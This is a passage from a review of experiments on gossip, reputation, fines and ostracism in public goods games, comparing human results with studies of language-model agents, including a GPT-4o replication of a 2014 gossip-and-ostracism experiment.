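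It also supports the favourable results in one respect, because cooperation rose from 15–25 percent to 85–90 percent when agents could choose partners by reputation. (The low starting figures probably count only encounters in which both agents cooperated, since two agents that each cooperate half the time will both cooperate in a quarter of their encounters.) However, partner choice worked just as well without any gossip, and the kind of gossip made little difference. Agents that had cooperated kept choosing each other, so they presumably had enough experience of their own to outweigh false stories.

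### How often people lie

Experiments with people are more reassuring about the first objection. In *Will Any Gossip Do?* (Fonseca and Peters, 2017), 288 participants in Exeter played 15 rounds of a trust game, in which a trustee decides how much to return to an investor. In some sessions, investors gossiped by writing to the trustee's next investor. In others, the computer passed on an accurate summary, or nobody passed on anything.

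About 20 percent of the messages contained something false. Even so, by the last five rounds investors trusted trustees as much with gossip as with accurate summaries, and more than with no information. With either gossip or accurate summaries, trustees returned about twice the share of their points that they did when nobody could pass on information.

The lies did little damage partly because many of them still identified people who had behaved badly. Of the investors who admitted lying, 53 percent said they had exaggerated bad behaviour to punish it. A message that someone returned nothing, when they returned a little, is false but still a useful warning.

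Random errors did more harm. In a fourth version, each investor had a 50 percent chance of receiving a message meant for somebody else, and everyone knew this. Trust fell to a level that the researchers couldn't distinguish from trust in the version without messages. Even with gossip this unreliable, trustees still returned more than they did without messages.

People lie more when they can gain from it. *Truth, Lies, and Gossip* (Peters and Fonseca, 2020) divided the investors among its 320 participants into red and blue teams. In half of the sessions, each member of the team that earned more won a bonus of five Australian dollars. There, investors lied in 43 percent of their messages to rivals and 20 percent of those to teammates. Without the bonus, they lied in about 20 percent of messages to investors of either colour. Similarly, in the experiment by Giardini and colleagues, 22 percent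 of first-hand messages contradicted what the sender had seen.

Investors in the contest were rightly more wary of messages from rivals. When a message said that a trustee had returned half of the points instead of none, investors sent 3.4 more tokens if it came from a teammate and 1.7 more if it came from a rival. Yet neither overall trust nor the share that trustees returned fell measurably.

That result may not carry over to everyday life, because the researchers hadn't told the trustees about the contest, so the trustees believed their reputations mattered as much as ever. Employees usually know which colleagues are competing, and they may stop trying to earn a good reputation if they expect rivals to lie about them anyway.

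Peters and Fonseca also distinguished exaggerations from lies that made a trustworthy person look untrustworthy or the reverse. Without a contest, exaggeration strengthened the link between how a trustee had behaved and how the next investor treated them. Lies that reversed the truth destroyed that link, and these were the lies investors told more often to rivals.

People may struggle to tell when gossip is false. In *Is It Costly to Deceive?* (2021), Fonseca and Peters had 160 students pass on messages in groups where the top half of earners won a bonus, and 36 percent of the messages were lies. After playing with the person a message described, students judged correctly whether it was true 62 percent of the time. That is better than chance, but someone who believed every message would have been right about 64 percent of the time. Students were better at catching false praise than false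 accusations, probably because someone who believes an accusation sends the accused player little or nothing and so never finds out that it was false.

Honest warnings didn't earn their writers much trust either. At the end, each student decided how many tokens to entrust to the person who had written their latest message. Writers of true messages received an average of 5.9 tokens if they had described a trustworthy person and 2.8 if they had described an untrustworthy one. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 160 such decisions. Warnings about free-riders are the most useful messages in a public goods game, and people may send fewer of them if bad news makes readers trust the writer less.

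### Does a second opinion help?

Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, tested whether checking a story with someone else protects against lies. In their experiment, 234 students in Budapest played prisoner's dilemmas and sent each other happy, neutral or sad faces about other players. The students also scored each other out of 100 for trustworthiness, and a student earned more if their average score was higher than those of five assigned rivals.

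Students sent more negative messages about their rivals. They cooperated 31 percent of the time in sessions where they could ask a second person about the same player, compared with 42 percent in ordinary sessions, where the second message could be about someone new.

Each version had only four sessions, so this doesn't prove that checking reduces cooperation. It could plausibly do so because asking twice about one player leaves less chance to hear about others, and the two answers often conflicted. Students also sent fewer messages when checking was possible, using 74 percent of their opportunities instead of 95 percent.

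In Sommerfeld and colleagues' experiments in Germany and Austria, reading several comments did help people decide whom to support. The commenters had seen a player's full record, whereas the students in Budapest had often seen one decision or none. Additional opinions probably help only when the people giving them know what happened.

Surprisingly, students cooperated more when competition for reputation was stronger. They cooperated 44 percent of the time when each point of lead over their rivals was worth 20 forints, and 32 percent of the time when it was worth 2. Samu and Takács credit the competition, but the larger payment also changed the incentives. A student gained 500 forints by defecting, which equaled the value of 25 reputation points per round at the higher rate. At the lower rate, it would have taken 250 points to match that gain, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Paying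 people more for a good reputation might therefore have worked as well without rivals.

*Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* (Samu, Számadó and Takács, 2020) reports an earlier experiment of the same kind, in which the benefit of gossip disappeared quickly. Introducing gossip clearly raised cooperation in only one of four versions, from 21 to 33 percent, and cooperation later fell back to its starting level or lower in all four. Players couldn't choose or exclude partners in either experiment.

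### Turning on generous members

Accurate information doesn't help if a group uses it against the wrong people. In *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, Parks and Stone (2010) set out to study how people treat members who abuse a shared resource. To their surprise, participants also wanted to expel members who gave a lot and used little. A computer controlled these generous players, according to Scientific American.

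Parks and Stone found the same result in two more studies, which ruled out the explanation that the generous members seemed confused or unpredictable. In a fourth study, some participants thought these members set an undesirable standard, and others thought they were breaking the rules. According to WSU News, participants often explained their choice by saying "the person is making me look bad".

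The complaint makes some sense if a group excludes whoever gives least. In the experiment at Brown University, the contribution needed to be safe from expulsion rose with the average, so each generous member made it harder for the others to stay safe. Yet the 2014 groups never excluded anyone who had been the top contributor in their previous group. One likely reason is that excluding a full contributor cost each of the others 5 points. Another is that the computer split the fund equally, so nobody could give a lot and then refuse their share. Refusing it may have made the generous players in Parks and Stone's studies look odd or self-righteous.

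Some groups punish high contributors in ordinary public goods games. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with fines in 16 places around the world. Players in some places fined only low contributors, but in others they fined high contributors just as much, which cancelled the benefit of fines in some of those places.

According to *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment*, students cooperated readily in cities such as Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich, while in cities such as Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens many paid to punish generous players. Fehr and Gächter's famous results therefore came from a city, Zurich, where fines work unusually well.

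Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of high contributors in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. With 16 groups of participants, they can't separate the effects of these two factors from those of other differences between countries. They studied fines, which a single player can impose, whereas a vote to exclude someone needs a second supporter before it does any harm, so one spiteful player can do less damage. But the 2014 experiment took place at a single university, and nobody knows whether voters in Athens or Muscat would have been as sensible.

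### After being shut out

Exclusion can also make people less generous. In *Ostracism and sharing in an intergroup context*, Reem and Zeev-Wolf (2023) cite studies in which excluded people donated, volunteered and helped less, and cooperated less in a public goods game. They wanted to know whether excluded people turn against everyone or only the group that rejected them.

In one experiment, 258 online workers were assigned to a "blue" team, supposedly because of their taste in pictures. Each worker played a virtual game of catch with two teammates, who were really computer programs. In the exclusion condition, the worker received the ball twice at the start and never again. Afterwards, the workers said how much of a possible $5 prize they would share with another person.

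| Average amount shared | After inclusion | After exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| With a teammate from the game | $1.50 | $0.63 |
| With a member of another team | $0.86 | $0.77 |

Exclusion made a clear difference only to what people shared with their own team. The excluded workers gave their teammates about as much as they gave outsiders, so exclusion seems mainly to have stopped them favouring their team, rather than made them try to hurt it. In a second study, excluded people were also reluctant to share with blue team members they had never played with. This reluctance could make excluded members less likely to cooperate if their group takes them back.

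But these workers had done nothing to deserve exclusion, and they couldn't regain their place. In the 2014 game, players could usually avoid a second exclusion by contributing more. Excluded players did contribute more when they returned, although part of that rise was probably regression to the mean. A person can also resent a group and still contribute to stay in it. To find out whether the 2014 players had reformed or were only trying to avoid another exclusion, an experimenter could ask them to share money with former group members when no further vote was possible.

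Letting excluded players return doesn't remove all resentment, and some returning players in Lyon voted out of revenge. Exclusion seems most likely to improve behaviour when people see it as a response to what they did and can avoid it by acting differently.

### What threats hide

When people contribute under threat, their contributions reveal less about what they would do without the threat. This matters for groups that will later have to cooperate when nobody can enforce cooperation. *Exclude the bad actors or learn about the group* (Hugh-Jones and Reinstein, 2014) gives the examples of a trade union before a long strike and a unit of soldiers before combat.

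In an experiment that modelled the problem, 150 people in Jena played a two-stage game in groups of five. In the first stage, three members could each contribute up to 4 points to a small fund. The other two saw the contributions and could vote to exclude one of the three. In the second stage, everyone still in the group could contribute up to 10 points to a larger fund, with no further votes.

In one version, voters could see how much each person had contributed. In the other, they saw the amounts but not who had given them, so they could only exclude someone at random.

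| Average contribution | Contributors identified | Contributors anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, out of 4 | 2.42 | 2.14 |
| Second stage, out of 10 | 2.89 | 4.34 |

The threat of targeted exclusion raised contributions slightly, but players gave a third less once it was gone. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein explain that selfish players have a strong reason to imitate cooperative ones when a low contribution can get them excluded. Conditional cooperators can't tell the two apart, so they become cautious. In line with this, first-stage contributions predicted second-stage contributions less well when voters could identify the contributors. Players seemed to understand this, since in that case they also relied less on first-stage contributions when paid to predict what others would do next.

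The size of the effect is uncertain because the players kept meeting others from the same set of 15, and each version had only five such sets. But the effect is consistent with the sharp drops in contributions at Brown and Magdeburg in rounds that were not followed by a vote.

A field experiment in Namibia found another situation where anonymity may help. Hoenow (2025), in *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation*, had 144 villagers play a single round in groups of four. Each had 10 coins, and contributions to the group fund were doubled. The average payout was more than a day's wage for farm work. Half of the villagers sat with their group, while the other half knew only that their three partners were among 11 people they could see. Everyone contributed in private, for example behind a building, so nobody learned what any other person had given.

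Villagers contributed 4.4 coins when they didn't know their partners and 3.3 when they did, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.065). Among the 114 who answered both questions about the rules correctly, the gap was wider (4.7 coins against 2.9) and significant. Conditional cooperation doesn't explain the gap, because villagers in both conditions expected their partners to give about 6 coins.

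Hoenow suggests that villagers who didn't know who their partners were may have thought of them as the village in general, while seeing particular people reminded the other villagers of rivalries over land and other resources. Those who didn't know their partners may also have overestimated their chances of playing with friends or relatives. Villagers who did know their partners gave more when more of them were friends or family, and groups made up entirely of friends and family gave about as much as the anonymous groups.

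The villagers knew who was in their group but not who had given what, so they had no contributions to gossip about, and the experiment doesn't show that gossip or reputation reduces cooperation. Beersma and Van Kleef found that people contributed more when likely gossipers could see who had given what. Knowing who is in the group may help only when the group also knows what each person did.

### When the sanctions should work

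The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* points out that whether a good reputation is worth building depends partly on how reliable the information is and how many interactions lie ahead. The incentives in the 2014 game give a rough idea of how reliable the information has to be. A selfish player in that game did better by contributing if free-riding raised the risk of exclusion by more than about 31 percentage points, and three honest negative notes raised that risk by about 61 points.

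If a share f of players arrive in their next group with the wrong reputation, with free-riders taken for contributors and vice versa, the increase in risk from free-riding shrinks to 61 × (1 − 2f) points. It falls below 31 when f reaches about a quarter, and selfish players then have no reason to contribute. Exaggerated notes don't increase f, because the player described still gets the right reputation. Lies by rivals often do, so gossip should work best when the people passing it on saw what happened and don't gain from damaging the target's reputation.

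Listeners also need a way to act on gossip that affects only the person it is about, such as a vote or a choice of partner. A vote will help only if most members agree that free-riders are the ones to vote against. An organiser can check this early by looking at who the first votes are against. If they are often against generous members, trouble is likely.

Excluded members are more likely to cooperate again if they know why the group excluded them and what they would have to do to stay in it after returning. The group also needs to keep the power to exclude for as long as it relies on the threat of exclusion to get members to contribute. If it expects a time when it can't exclude anyone, it could make some earlier contributions anonymous and announce only the amounts, so that members learn how many of them contribute without that threat.

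## How do language models play public goods games with and without fines?

Language models often start a public goods game much as people do, but most of those tested don't reduce their contributions as the game goes on. Fines lowered contributions in several small or older models and raised them in eight newer ones. The baseline for any experiment that adds gossip or exclusion therefore depends heavily on the model.

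### Contributions without fines

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had groups of four copies of the same model play ten rounds with 20 points each and a marginal return of 0.4, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. The models were small ones that anyone can download. Of the eleven with complete results, eight started close to the human figure, but none ended close to it. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, three didn't change, and only Qwen3-32B declined. These are some of the results, as shares of the endowment:

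| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| People (benchmark) | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |

In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found the same lack of decline in one older model family, Qwen 2.5. Teo tested six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and varied the prompt's wording and the randomness of the answers. In the same game, contributions by students in St. Gallen had fallen by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, depending on size. Contributions fell in only a few versions, all of them 3-billion-parameter models told that they were competing, and none fell as fast as the students'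 contributions.

Teo concludes that the models don't revise their expectations during the game, but steady contributions don't prove this. When asked what they would give if the others gave a certain amount, the largest models behaved like conditional cooperators, adding about half a token for each extra token from the others. A player who gives 3.5 tokens plus half of the others' average will keep giving 7 in a group that starts at 7, even if that player updates its expectations perfectly. People's contributions fall because their average rule starts from a lower fixed amount.

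Models from the large AI companies vary just as much. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran 20-round games in groups of five with a marginal return of 0.32. Without messages or sanctions, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 gave between 8 and 12 of their 20 tokens on average. Grok 3 gave 1.5 and Qwen Plus gave nothing. These figures are not very reliable, because Gemini contributed something in 96 percent of its turns in one set of games and in 55.5 percent in another set with the same rules.

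Small changes to the prompt can affect contributions as much as the choice of model. Bin Tareaf raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions by 21 percentage points by describing each agent's character in a table instead of a sentence. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports that, in a game adapted from Fehr and Gächter's, contributions were near zero when agents were told to maximise their final earnings. Human participants usually know that they are playing for money, so it isn't obvious whether including that instruction makes the comparison with people fairer.

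### Do models stop cooperating in the last round?

Teo's models showed no sign of the last-round drop in contributions expected of selfish players. Even when the prompt stated that it was the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model contributed its usual amount at four of the five randomness settings. Teo treats the exception as noise.

Teo contrasts this with Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a study of 25 models in 38 games, which Teo summarises as finding that models collapse to defection in the last round. Affonso's own figures show that only some of them do:

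| Share of cooperative choices | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso and Teo also used different games. Affonso's percentages combine results from three public goods games and other dilemmas, and the larger models' figures come mostly from two-player prisoner's dilemmas. Those models played only against simple programs with fixed strategies, once per combination, whereas Teo's models played with copies of themselves.

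These opponents explain much of the table. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent after an opponent defected. Its 57 percent cooperation rate in the last round therefore mostly reflects how many opponents were still cooperating, and it seems to have played that round like any other. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection makes sense against an opponent that copies its previous move, because in the standard prisoner's dilemma the most profitable response is to cooperate until the last round and then defect.

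Teo suggests that working out what to do in the last round may take a larger model than the ones in the draft. That may be part of the answer, but Claude Opus 4.6 is much more capable than Qwen 2.5, and its contributions didn't drop in the last round either. The prompts may also explain some of the difference. Affonso's numbered every round, and the models gave reasons for their choices, while Teo's asked only for an amount. Running Qwen 2.5 with Affonso's prompt and Gemini 3 Pro with Teo's, in the same public goods game, would help separate these explanations.

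A drop in contributions in the last round doesn't prove that a model worked out the incentives. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always paid more, and three of ten models still defected at the end. Those three may have been repeating a pattern from published experiments.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose whether to join a group with sanctions. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model chose between two groups and then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to their own group's fund. One group had no sanctions. In the other, members could then spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or fine each other. Each token spent gave the recipient 1 token if it was a reward, or took 3 from the target if it was a fine.

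The researchers based their game on a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, which is also the source of the human figures. Free-riding here means giving 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riding | Fines per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | Near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
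| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

Llama-3.3-70B matched people's contributions and their preference for sanctions. But people mostly fined each other, while every model gave more rewards than fines. In this game, a reward moves a token from one player to another, so it doesn't change the group's total, whereas each token spent on a fine reduces that total by 4.

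Even a few fines were expensive. Without fines, an agent would earn an average of 40 tokens per round plus 0.6 times the average contribution. GPT-4o's agents, which almost never used fines, earned 48.1 tokens, close to the 48.2 expected without them. Llama's agents contributed more and should have earned 51.2, but they earned only 46.8. Since rewards cancel out across the group, fines must account for the difference of about 4 tokens per agent per round.

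### Does reasoning cause free-riding?

The bottom five rows of the table show reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the other four models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing maximised its payoff because the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation. The result held for o1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B when the researchers varied the game's parameters and retold it as a story.

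The comparison can't show that reasoning was the cause, though, because all of the reasoning models came from one company and differed from the other models in more than their reasoning. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 12.6 at high effort. Free-riding was also most common at high effort, because those agents swung between cooperating and defecting. But o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview each played only one game, so their figures are especially uncertain.

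Affonso's data allow a cleaner test, because two models played both with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 percent of the time with reasoning and 39.8 percent without. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5 percent of the time with reasoning and 28.5 percent without. But when Bin Tareaf told Qwen3-8B to think step by step in a prisoner's dilemma, its cooperation fell by 99 percentage points. Reasoning evidently makes some models defect but barely changes how others play.

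How a company trains its models seems to matter more, and the training can change from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's small models in Affonso's study, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The early 2025 finding about o1 and o3-mini is therefore a poor guide to how current reasoning models would play.

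### What happened when models could fine each other

Agents in Teo's experiment could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. Adding this option lowered final-round contributions for every size of Qwen 2.5, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Teo estimates that fines had raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens.

In the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more received more fines, while the 32-billion-parameter model mostly fined low contributors. Retaliation doesn't explain the fines on high contributors, since agents that had just been fined were no more likely to fine others. Calling the fines "deductions", "fees" or "points" didn't consistently help. The amount of fining is uncertain because Teo's software recorded a fine of zero whenever it couldn't read an answer.

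In Bin Tareaf's experiment, fines lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on fines. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never fined anyone, and their contributions didn't change. A few of the other models, such as Gemma-2-9B, already gave almost everything without fines, so their contributions could hardly rise.

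Newer models gave the opposite result. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, simulated 30 classic social experiments with eight models:

- Claude Sonnet 5
- GPT-6 Luna
- GLM-5.3
- DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash
- Kimi-K2.6
- MiniMax-M2.7
- Qwen3.8-27B
- Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

In one experiment, each model played a five-round public goods game for four agents five times with fines and five times without. Fines raised final-round contributions in 36 of the 40 comparisons and made no difference in the other four. The average gain was about 35 percent of the endowment, well below the gains among students in Zurich, which were 52 percent for strangers and 75 percent for partners. The students, however, played twice as many rounds.

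In one of these comparisons, contributions without fines fell from 46 percent of the endowment to zero in five rounds. With fines, they rose from 49 to 56 percent in the second round and stayed there, although the agents imposed no fines after the first ones. So at least one of the newer models can reproduce both the decline in contributions seen in people and the way fines prevent it.

It isn't clear why these results differ so much from Teo's. Teo's agents gave only 8 to 16 of their 20 tokens in the final round without fines, so the difference can't be due to a lack of room to improve. Model size alone probably doesn't explain it either, since two of the newer models, both Qwen, are about as large as the biggest one Teo tested. Better training may have helped. Zheng and colleagues also gave each agent the personality, age and education of a real survey respondent, which may have made the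 agents behave more like people. Nobody has yet run the old and new models with the same prompt.

Seyedin and colleagues let a single manager, instead of every player, sanction others. The manager saw what each agent had contributed and could spend up to 10 tokens on fines and 10 on rewards. Each token spent lowered or raised an agent's payoff by three. The share of turns in which Grok 3 contributed anything rose from 16 to 100 percent, and Qwen Plus's share rose from zero to between 56 and 76 percent. The researchers attribute the increases to the manager's power to enforce cooperation.

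However, in that comparison, only the groups with managers could send messages. Messages alone raised Grok's figure to 95 percent and Qwen's to 62 percent, so the manager may have added little.

Groups that mixed five of the six models give a better idea of the manager's effect, because their agents could send messages whether or not they had a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, and by only half a point in the mix that didn't. When Qwen and Grok were in the same group without a manager, their contributions fell towards zero by round 20. But four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent cooperating for all 20 rounds without sanctions.

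## Did language-model agents reproduce the 2014 experiment?

They mostly did. Cross and colleagues had agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o play all three games from the 2014 experiment. The best version of these agents contributed least in the basic game, more with gossip, and most with gossip and ostracism, as people had. But this happened only after the researchers added a prompt telling the agents to maximise their own earnings. Even then, the ostracism vote added less than half as many points as it had with people.

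### How an agent reaches a decision

The researchers used Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library for simulations with language-model agents. Its Game Master runs the simulated world. As *Doing Things with Words* (2025) explains, the Game Master takes in the agents' actions, describes the results to them in English, updates the variables and advances the clock. In a public goods game, the variables include each agent's points.

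Designers built the agents from reusable components, an approach that comes from video games, according to *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025). In this simulation, most of the components were questions, and the set of questions is the agent's architecture. GPT-4o answered the questions, and its answers became part of the prompt for the agent's decision.

The simplest agents had only a summary of events so far, a question about the situation they faced, and a question about what to do. Cross and colleagues tested four additions:

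- A personality. Each agent received a character and described how that character would approach the game, including whether it cared more about the group or its own payoff. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 40 characters, among them a charity director who believes in karma and a ruthless executive.
- Questions about the other players' minds, which psychologists call theory of mind. The agent predicted what the others would do in later rounds and how they would react to its own choice.
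- A question about strategy. The prompt told the agent to focus selfishly on its long-term earnings, learn from the most successful players, and consider whether to cooperate more or less as the rounds went on.
- A question about how the agent felt.

In the final prompt, GPT-4o was instructed to think step by step about what the character would decide. The rules followed those of 2014, except that a point was nominally worth $1 instead of 2.5 cents. Each architecture had five runs of 24 agents, for a total of 120. There were 40 characters, so each must have appeared about three times on average.

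### Six effects to match

Cross and colleagues developed their first architecture on an experiment about punishment rather than gossip. In that experiment, which Jordan and colleagues published in 2016, an observer could pay $2 to take $6 from someone who had refused to share. People placed more trust in observers who punished than in those who didn't, and the punishers were in fact more trustworthy. The simplest agents all punished, so there were no non-punishers to compare them with. Giving agents personalities produced some variation, but they sent punishers more money only when they were also prompted to think about their partner's mind. The researchers called this combination the social architecture and then used it in the public goods game.

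There they looked for six effects from the 2014 results. Three were differences between the games' totals, and three were trends over the rounds. An effect counted as reproduced if it went in the same direction as in people and was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Applying that test to the published statistics gives these results:

| Effect in people | Social | Social + strategy | Social + emotion | Personality only | Neither personality nor theory of mind |
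|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More with gossip than in the basic game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More with gossip and ostracism than in the basic game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More with gossip and ostracism than with gossip alone | No difference | Yes | Reversed | No difference | No difference |
| Rise with gossip and ostracism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No trend | Yes |
| Fall with gossip alone | Rise | No trend | Rise | Rise | Rise |
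| Fall in the basic game | No trend | Yes | Rise | No trend | No trend |
| Matches | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The social agents responded to gossip but barely to the ostracism vote. Their contributions rose over time in both gossip games, and the totals in the two games were too close to tell apart. In the basic game, contributions didn't fall significantly, which fits what other researchers have found with many language models.

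Cross and colleagues thought agents might need to think harder about their earnings, or might need something like the feelings that make people wary after somebody exploits them. They tested a strategy prompt for the first idea and an emotion prompt for the second. The strategy prompt fixed two of the three failures. The emotion prompt made the results worse. Contributions rose in every game, and agents gave slightly more with gossip alone than with gossip and ostracism (p = 0.005). Agents with both prompts behaved much like those with only the strategy prompt.

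A score of five out of six slightly overstates the agents' success. If the total is higher with gossip than in the basic game, and higher with ostracism than with gossip, then it must also be higher with ostracism than in the basic game, so the three differences between totals count as only two separate successes. The researchers also wrote the strategy and emotion prompts after seeing where the social agents fell short, so the result shows that some set of prompts can produce most of the human pattern, which is easier than predicting the pattern in advance. As a check, the researchers ran the strategic agents through the earlier punishment experiment, and its main findings still held.

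The trends are the least reliable part of the scorecard. The agents' trend tests have 4 degrees of freedom, compared with 215 in the human study, so they can easily fail to detect a real trend. For instance, the social agents' trend in the basic game fell just short of significance (p ≈ 0.056).

### What the strategy prompt changed

The scorecard ignores how large the effects were. These are the average contributions over six rounds, out of 60 points:

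| | Basic | Gossip | Gossip with ostracism | Added by gossip | Added by the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.54 | 29.79 | 42.89 | 12.25 | 13.10 |
| Social | 27.35 | 35.54 | 36.68 | 8.19 | 1.14 |
| Social + strategy | 12.54 | 30.39 | 35.76 | 17.85 | 5.37 |
| Social + emotion | 29.13 | 36.76 | 34.62 | 7.63 | −2.14 |
| Personality only | 29.63 | 32.73 | 33.25 | 3.10 | 0.52 |
| Neither personality nor theory of mind | 24.51 | 31.87 | 32.37 | 7.36 | 0.50 |

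Gossip and ostracism together raised contributions by about the same amount in people (25.35 points) and in the strategic agents (23.22 points), but gossip accounted for about half of the gain in people and about three quarters in the agents.

The strategy prompt lowered contributions in the two games without ostracism, by 5 points in the game with gossip and by 15 points in the game without it. In the ostracism game, the total for agents given this prompt was about a point lower than the social agents' total. So the vote's effect appeared because the agents gave less when nobody could exclude them.

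That is roughly how a selfish player should behave. Oddly, though, agents told to be selfish still gave half their points in the gossip game. GPT-4o seems to act as if a bad reputation is harmful even when the next group can't exclude anyone.

In the gossip game, too, people and agents behaved differently despite similar totals. The strategic agents' total was within a point of the human one, but people started at about 6 points and averaged 4.8 in the later rounds, while the agents stayed at about 5 throughout. Feinberg and colleagues suspected that notes about free-riders discouraged the people who read them. Perhaps the agents gave more because others could write about them, but didn't give less after reading bad notes about others. Comparing contributions after good and bad notes would test this, but Cross and colleagues don't report that comparison.

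They also don't report how often agents voted somebody out, or whether an excluded agent's missed round counted as zero, as it did in the 2014 experiment. Both affect how to interpret the vote's weak effect. If missed rounds counted as zero and agents often excluded each other, those still playing may have given nearly as much as people did. If agents rarely excluded anyone, they gave less than people did under the threat of exclusion.

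### Did the personalities matter?

Cross and colleagues conclude from their comparisons that personalities and theory of mind are both important. Their public goods results support this less well than the punishment experiment does. Agents with neither matched the same three of the six effects as the social agents, and gossip raised their contributions by 7.4 points, compared with 8.2 for the social agents. GPT-4o evidently gives more when others can gossip about it, even without a personality or a prompt about other minds.

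Agents with a personality but no theory of mind did worst. For them, the overall difference between the three games wasn't significant, although the difference between the gossip and basic games was. None of the versions without theory of mind appears to have included the strategy prompt. An agent with only the strategy prompt therefore still needs to be tested, since it might do just as well as one with the full set.

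There is some evidence that the strategy prompt overrode the personalities. If characters matter, an agent that is generous in one game should tend to be generous in the next. The published figures are enough to estimate this correlation, r. For two games with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, a mean difference d, n players and a test statistic F,

r = (s₁² + s₂² − n × d²/F) / (2 × s₁ × s₂)

Among people, the correlation between the gossip and ostracism games is about 0.3. Among the social agents it is about 0.4, so their characters gave them fairly stable habits, much like those of real people. Among the strategic agents it is about zero, as it is among agents with no characters, though the strategic agents' correlation between the basic and ostracism games is still about 0.2. The prompt that brought the averages closest to the human ones seems to have made the charity director and the ruthless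 executive play much more alike.

Agents in the same run influenced each other, as players in the same session did in 2014, but the researchers treated all 120 agents as independent. The extra gain from the vote, 5.37 points, would no longer be statistically significant if the correlation between agents in the same run reached about 0.26. That is a fairly high correlation, so the gain is probably real for these prompts and this model. More runs would settle the question cheaply, since simulated players don't need to be recruited or paid.

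### Talking before each round

Cross and colleagues used the architecture that came close to the human results to predict the effect of adding an open discussion before each round, which the 2014 experiment hadn't tested. They kept the gossip and the vote. The agents' contributions rose from 35.76 to 38.17 points, most clearly in the first round. The researchers suggest that discussion let groups agree on norms directly instead of waiting for gossip to spread them.

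The gain is small, at 0.4 points per round, and the evidence for it is much weaker than for the gain from the vote. A correlation of only about 0.03 between agents in the same run would make it non-significant. The explanation is also hard to check, because agents that have just discussed cooperation have more text about it in their prompts, which might raise contributions even if the group agreed on nothing. A discussion of an unrelated topic would be a useful comparison.

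Nobody seems to have tested this combination on people. The closest experiment, *Creating Self-Sustained Social Norms through Communication and Ostracism* (Sheremeta, Tucker and Zhang, 2011), predates the simulation and compared discussion and exclusion as alternatives. Players stayed in the same groups of four for ten rounds, with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.6. Some groups could chat by text for 60 to 90 seconds before each round. Others could assign disapproval points after each round, and anyone who received more than half of the possible points sat out the next round but kept the endowment.

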